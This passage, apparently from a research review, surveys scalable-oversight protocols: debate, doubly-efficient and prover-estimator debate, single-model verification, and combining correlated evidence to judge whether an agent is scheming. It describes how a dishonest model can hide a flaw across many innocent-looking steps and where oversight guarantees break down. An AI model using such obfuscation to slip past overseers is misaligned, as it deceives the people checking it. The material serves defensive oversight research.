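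Barnes and Christiano believe that the problem also limits iterated amplification, where the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition with subquestions that the model can't answer. An overseer may have to work through the whole decomposition to tell it from a good one. Training could have a similar effect in step-level supervision, even though no opponent is trying to hide the flaw. If a model gets more reward for spreading a doubtful inference over many harmless-looking steps, it may learn to do so without any plan to deceive.

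An overseer could try to recognise obfuscated arguments by their form. Barnes and Christiano thought this would work for the argument about prime numbers, since the honest debater could explain why finding factors is much harder than testing for them, but they saw no such sign in the physics arguments. Honest arguments were also long, and an error in any of many steps could ruin them. Two that they had written out less than halfway already had around 30 claims each. When the debaters reached a claim small enough to judge, they might disagree only about whether it was certain or 96% likely. To side with the honest debater, a judge often needed to be at least 99% confident, which is hard for someone who doesn't know physics.

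The honest debater can't always avoid this by explaining how they really reached the answer. An expert may trust an approach to physics problems because it has worked many times before, and a judge without that experience can't check this. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson.

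Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so the experiments don't show how common truly obfuscated arguments are, though the logical recipe proves that they can exist. In Barnes and Christiano's view, an overseer can trust a long argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or if it fails only when many steps are wrong. If the 100-step argument failed only when at least 20 steps were wrong, 14 random checks would find a wrong step about 96% of the time.

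### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid hidden flaws by requiring one of the debaters to write out everything. In the simplest version of their protocol:

1. Model A writes a complete argument in steps that a person could check.
2. Model B reads it and points to a step that it claims is wrong.
3. The judge checks only this step, using the earlier steps that it depends on.

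In the 100-step argument, B may have to examine all 100 steps, but the judge checks only one. B doesn't have to solve a problem such as factoring a huge number, because A must write out every calculation that its claim depends on. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because neither the honest model nor the judge needs an impractical amount of computation. The honest model can win even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

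Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as a kind of process-based feedback. B acts as the step checker, and a person confirms or rejects its objection, but only during training. When the models are in use, the user accepts A's answer unless B objects.

The main restriction is that a complete argument must exist and be short enough for the models to write and read. The original idea of debate was more ambitious because the debaters would explore only a small part of an argument too large to write down. The 2023 protocol also assumes that models can predict how people would judge each step. This lets a model write an argument that people would accept, without having to ask them about every step.

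Another version allows for disagreement among people. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and A has to exclude studies with methodological flaws. For one study, A predicts that 75% of people would find such a flaw. If B objects, a group of people judge the study. A wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%; otherwise B wins.

This version works well only if small changes in people's judgements have little effect on the final answer. If the probability of each judgement changes by at most ε, the probability of the final answer can change by at most Kε, where K measures how sensitive the answer is. The number of human judgements needed for a disputed step grows with K². If a conclusion requires all of 100 separate judgements to be positive, K can be as high as 100, and the protocol saves nothing compared with asking people about every step.

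Even when K is small, the theorem guarantees only that the number of judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. With K = 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million samples to settle one dispute. That number comes from the constants in the proof, and a practical version would have to use far fewer samples.

### Estimating where a flaw might be

If the full argument is too long to write out, the honest model needs a way to win without finding the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two models different tasks. The prover answers the question and defends the answer. The estimator only assigns probabilities:

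1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator states how likely each answer is.
2. The prover splits its claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator states how likely the subclaims are to be true, including how they depend on each other.
4. The prover may object that the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high or too low, and earns a reward if the subclaims' probabilities support the objection.
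5. The prover chooses a subclaim, and the process repeats with it. In the last round, a person judges a single small claim.

In the 100-step argument with one flaw, the prover might divide the steps into ten groups of ten. The estimator knows the conclusion is false, so it gives the conclusion a probability of 0. It then says exactly one group contains a flaw and each group is 90% likely to be sound. The prover chooses a group, and the estimator gives each step in it a 99% chance of being sound. These estimates are consistent, so the prover can't earn anything by pointing out a contradiction.

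In the last round, the prover can claim that 99% is too low for one step. A person then checks the step. The prover gains 0.01 if the step is sound, which happens 99 times in 100, and loses 0.99 if it is the flawed one. On average the prover gains nothing, even though the estimator never found the flaw.

An honest prover whose 100 steps are all sound would gain only 0.01 each time. The protocol therefore favours arguments that don't depend on every detail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. An argument split once into 100 steps that all have to be right has ρ = 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certainly false.

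A conclusion based on a majority of studies is more stable. If 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, someone would have to overturn ten of those 40 to remove the majority. If the ten are chosen at random, each of the 40 has a 25% chance of being overturned, so ρ = 1/0.25 = 4.

The paper proves that a prover can win against any estimator if it can answer all the subquestions correctly and has a stable argument. It also proves that an estimator with computation comparable to the prover's can keep a dishonest prover from gaining on average, even if the argument is unstable and nobody can locate its flaws. The protocol may therefore reject a correct answer if the argument for it is unstable, but it still doesn't reward false answers on average.

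These guarantees weaken as trees get deeper. For a tree of depth d, an honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. With ρ = 4 and a depth of five, this is 1/4,096, while the reward in the last round alone can be as high as 1. The estimator's errors have to be smaller than the guaranteed reward for the guarantee to be useful, and the bound on its computation grows with the inverse square of the allowed error. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split. For ten subclaims, the exponential factor is 2³⁰, or about a billion, so each split has to have few subclaims.

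The case for both protocols rests mainly on mathematical proof, which doesn't establish that training would lead real models to the strategies in the theorems. Proofs can also contain hidden flaws. An earlier preprint on prover-estimator debate defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the people who wrote it later found the error and corrected the definition. The researchers behind the 2023 protocol had a computer check a slightly modified version of its theorem about uncertain judgements.

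### Checking one model without an opponent

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) question whether developers can rely on having two equally capable models, at least one of which is truthful. Equal ability matters less in doubly-efficient debate, where the honest model can beat a stronger opponent, but one model must still argue honestly. Chen and colleagues therefore ask what a judge can verify by questioning a single model.

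If a conclusion depends on many human judgements and any one of them could change it, the judge has to check them all, so oversight can't be efficient. Chen and colleagues therefore consider robust tasks, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the judgements are wrong. If the result of such a task is wrong, many judgements must be wrong, so a few random checks are likely to find one. In their most efficient protocol for robust tasks, the number of judgements the judge has to check grows with 1/ε, where ε is the fraction of judgements that can be wrong without changing the result, not with the length of the task.

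Random checks of the answers aren't enough, because the model's questions may also be wrong. An overseer who checks only the leaves of a subquestion tree can miss the same kind of error. The protocol therefore also requires the model to prove that its questions follow from the task. When later questions depend on earlier answers, some versions require the model to commit to all its questions and answers in advance by sending a short mathematical summary of them, so that it can't adjust them to the judge's choice of which ones to check.

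These proofs require the task to be written as a precise computation in which people make only the individual judgements. A plan in ordinary language would first have to be translated into this form, and the proof would not cover errors in the translation. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer, but this would not correct shared mistakes.

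### Passing judgements up the tree

Bowkis and colleagues argue that shared mistakes are a particular problem when an overseer combines evidence. They consider how developers might decide whether a new AI agent is scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Nobody can test this directly by deploying the agent where it could do serious harm, so the decision will depend on many research results, each providing some evidence. An overseer could judge these results separately and then pass the judgements up the tree to reach an overall probability.

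Suppose the overseer starts with a 50% probability of scheming and reads ten papers that each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and after reading them the overseer still thinks there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers therefore provide no evidence. The probability of scheming is then about 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50%, or 10%. This is about a hundred times as high, even though every paper may be correct about what it measured.

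Checking papers one at a time would not reveal dependencies between them, and comparing them in pairs might not either. If two fair coins are tossed, the first result, the second result and whether they match are independent in any pair, but any two determine the third. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to make such dependencies worse. Agents built from the same model share training data and biases, and they can produce far more papers than people can. Human reviewers also share biases.

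In most proposals for scalable oversight, recomposition is simple. Debate, for example, breaks a claim into a deductive argument, which holds if all its steps do. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing protocols don't handle uncertain, correlated evidence satisfactorily. Prover-estimator debate partly addresses this problem, since the estimator can state that several subclaims are likely to be wrong together. But it can do so only for a few subclaims at a time, and only if someone first suspects that they are connected.

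An overseer could reduce the problem by relying on a few key papers, but would then have to trust whoever selected them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead produce a few new studies that capture the findings of the whole collection, so that people have fewer results to check and combine. A second agent would try to predict the original papers' conclusions from the new studies alone, and the first agent's score would depend on how accurate those predictions were. But if the original papers all shared a mistake, the first agent would score well by producing studies that led to the same wrong conclusions.
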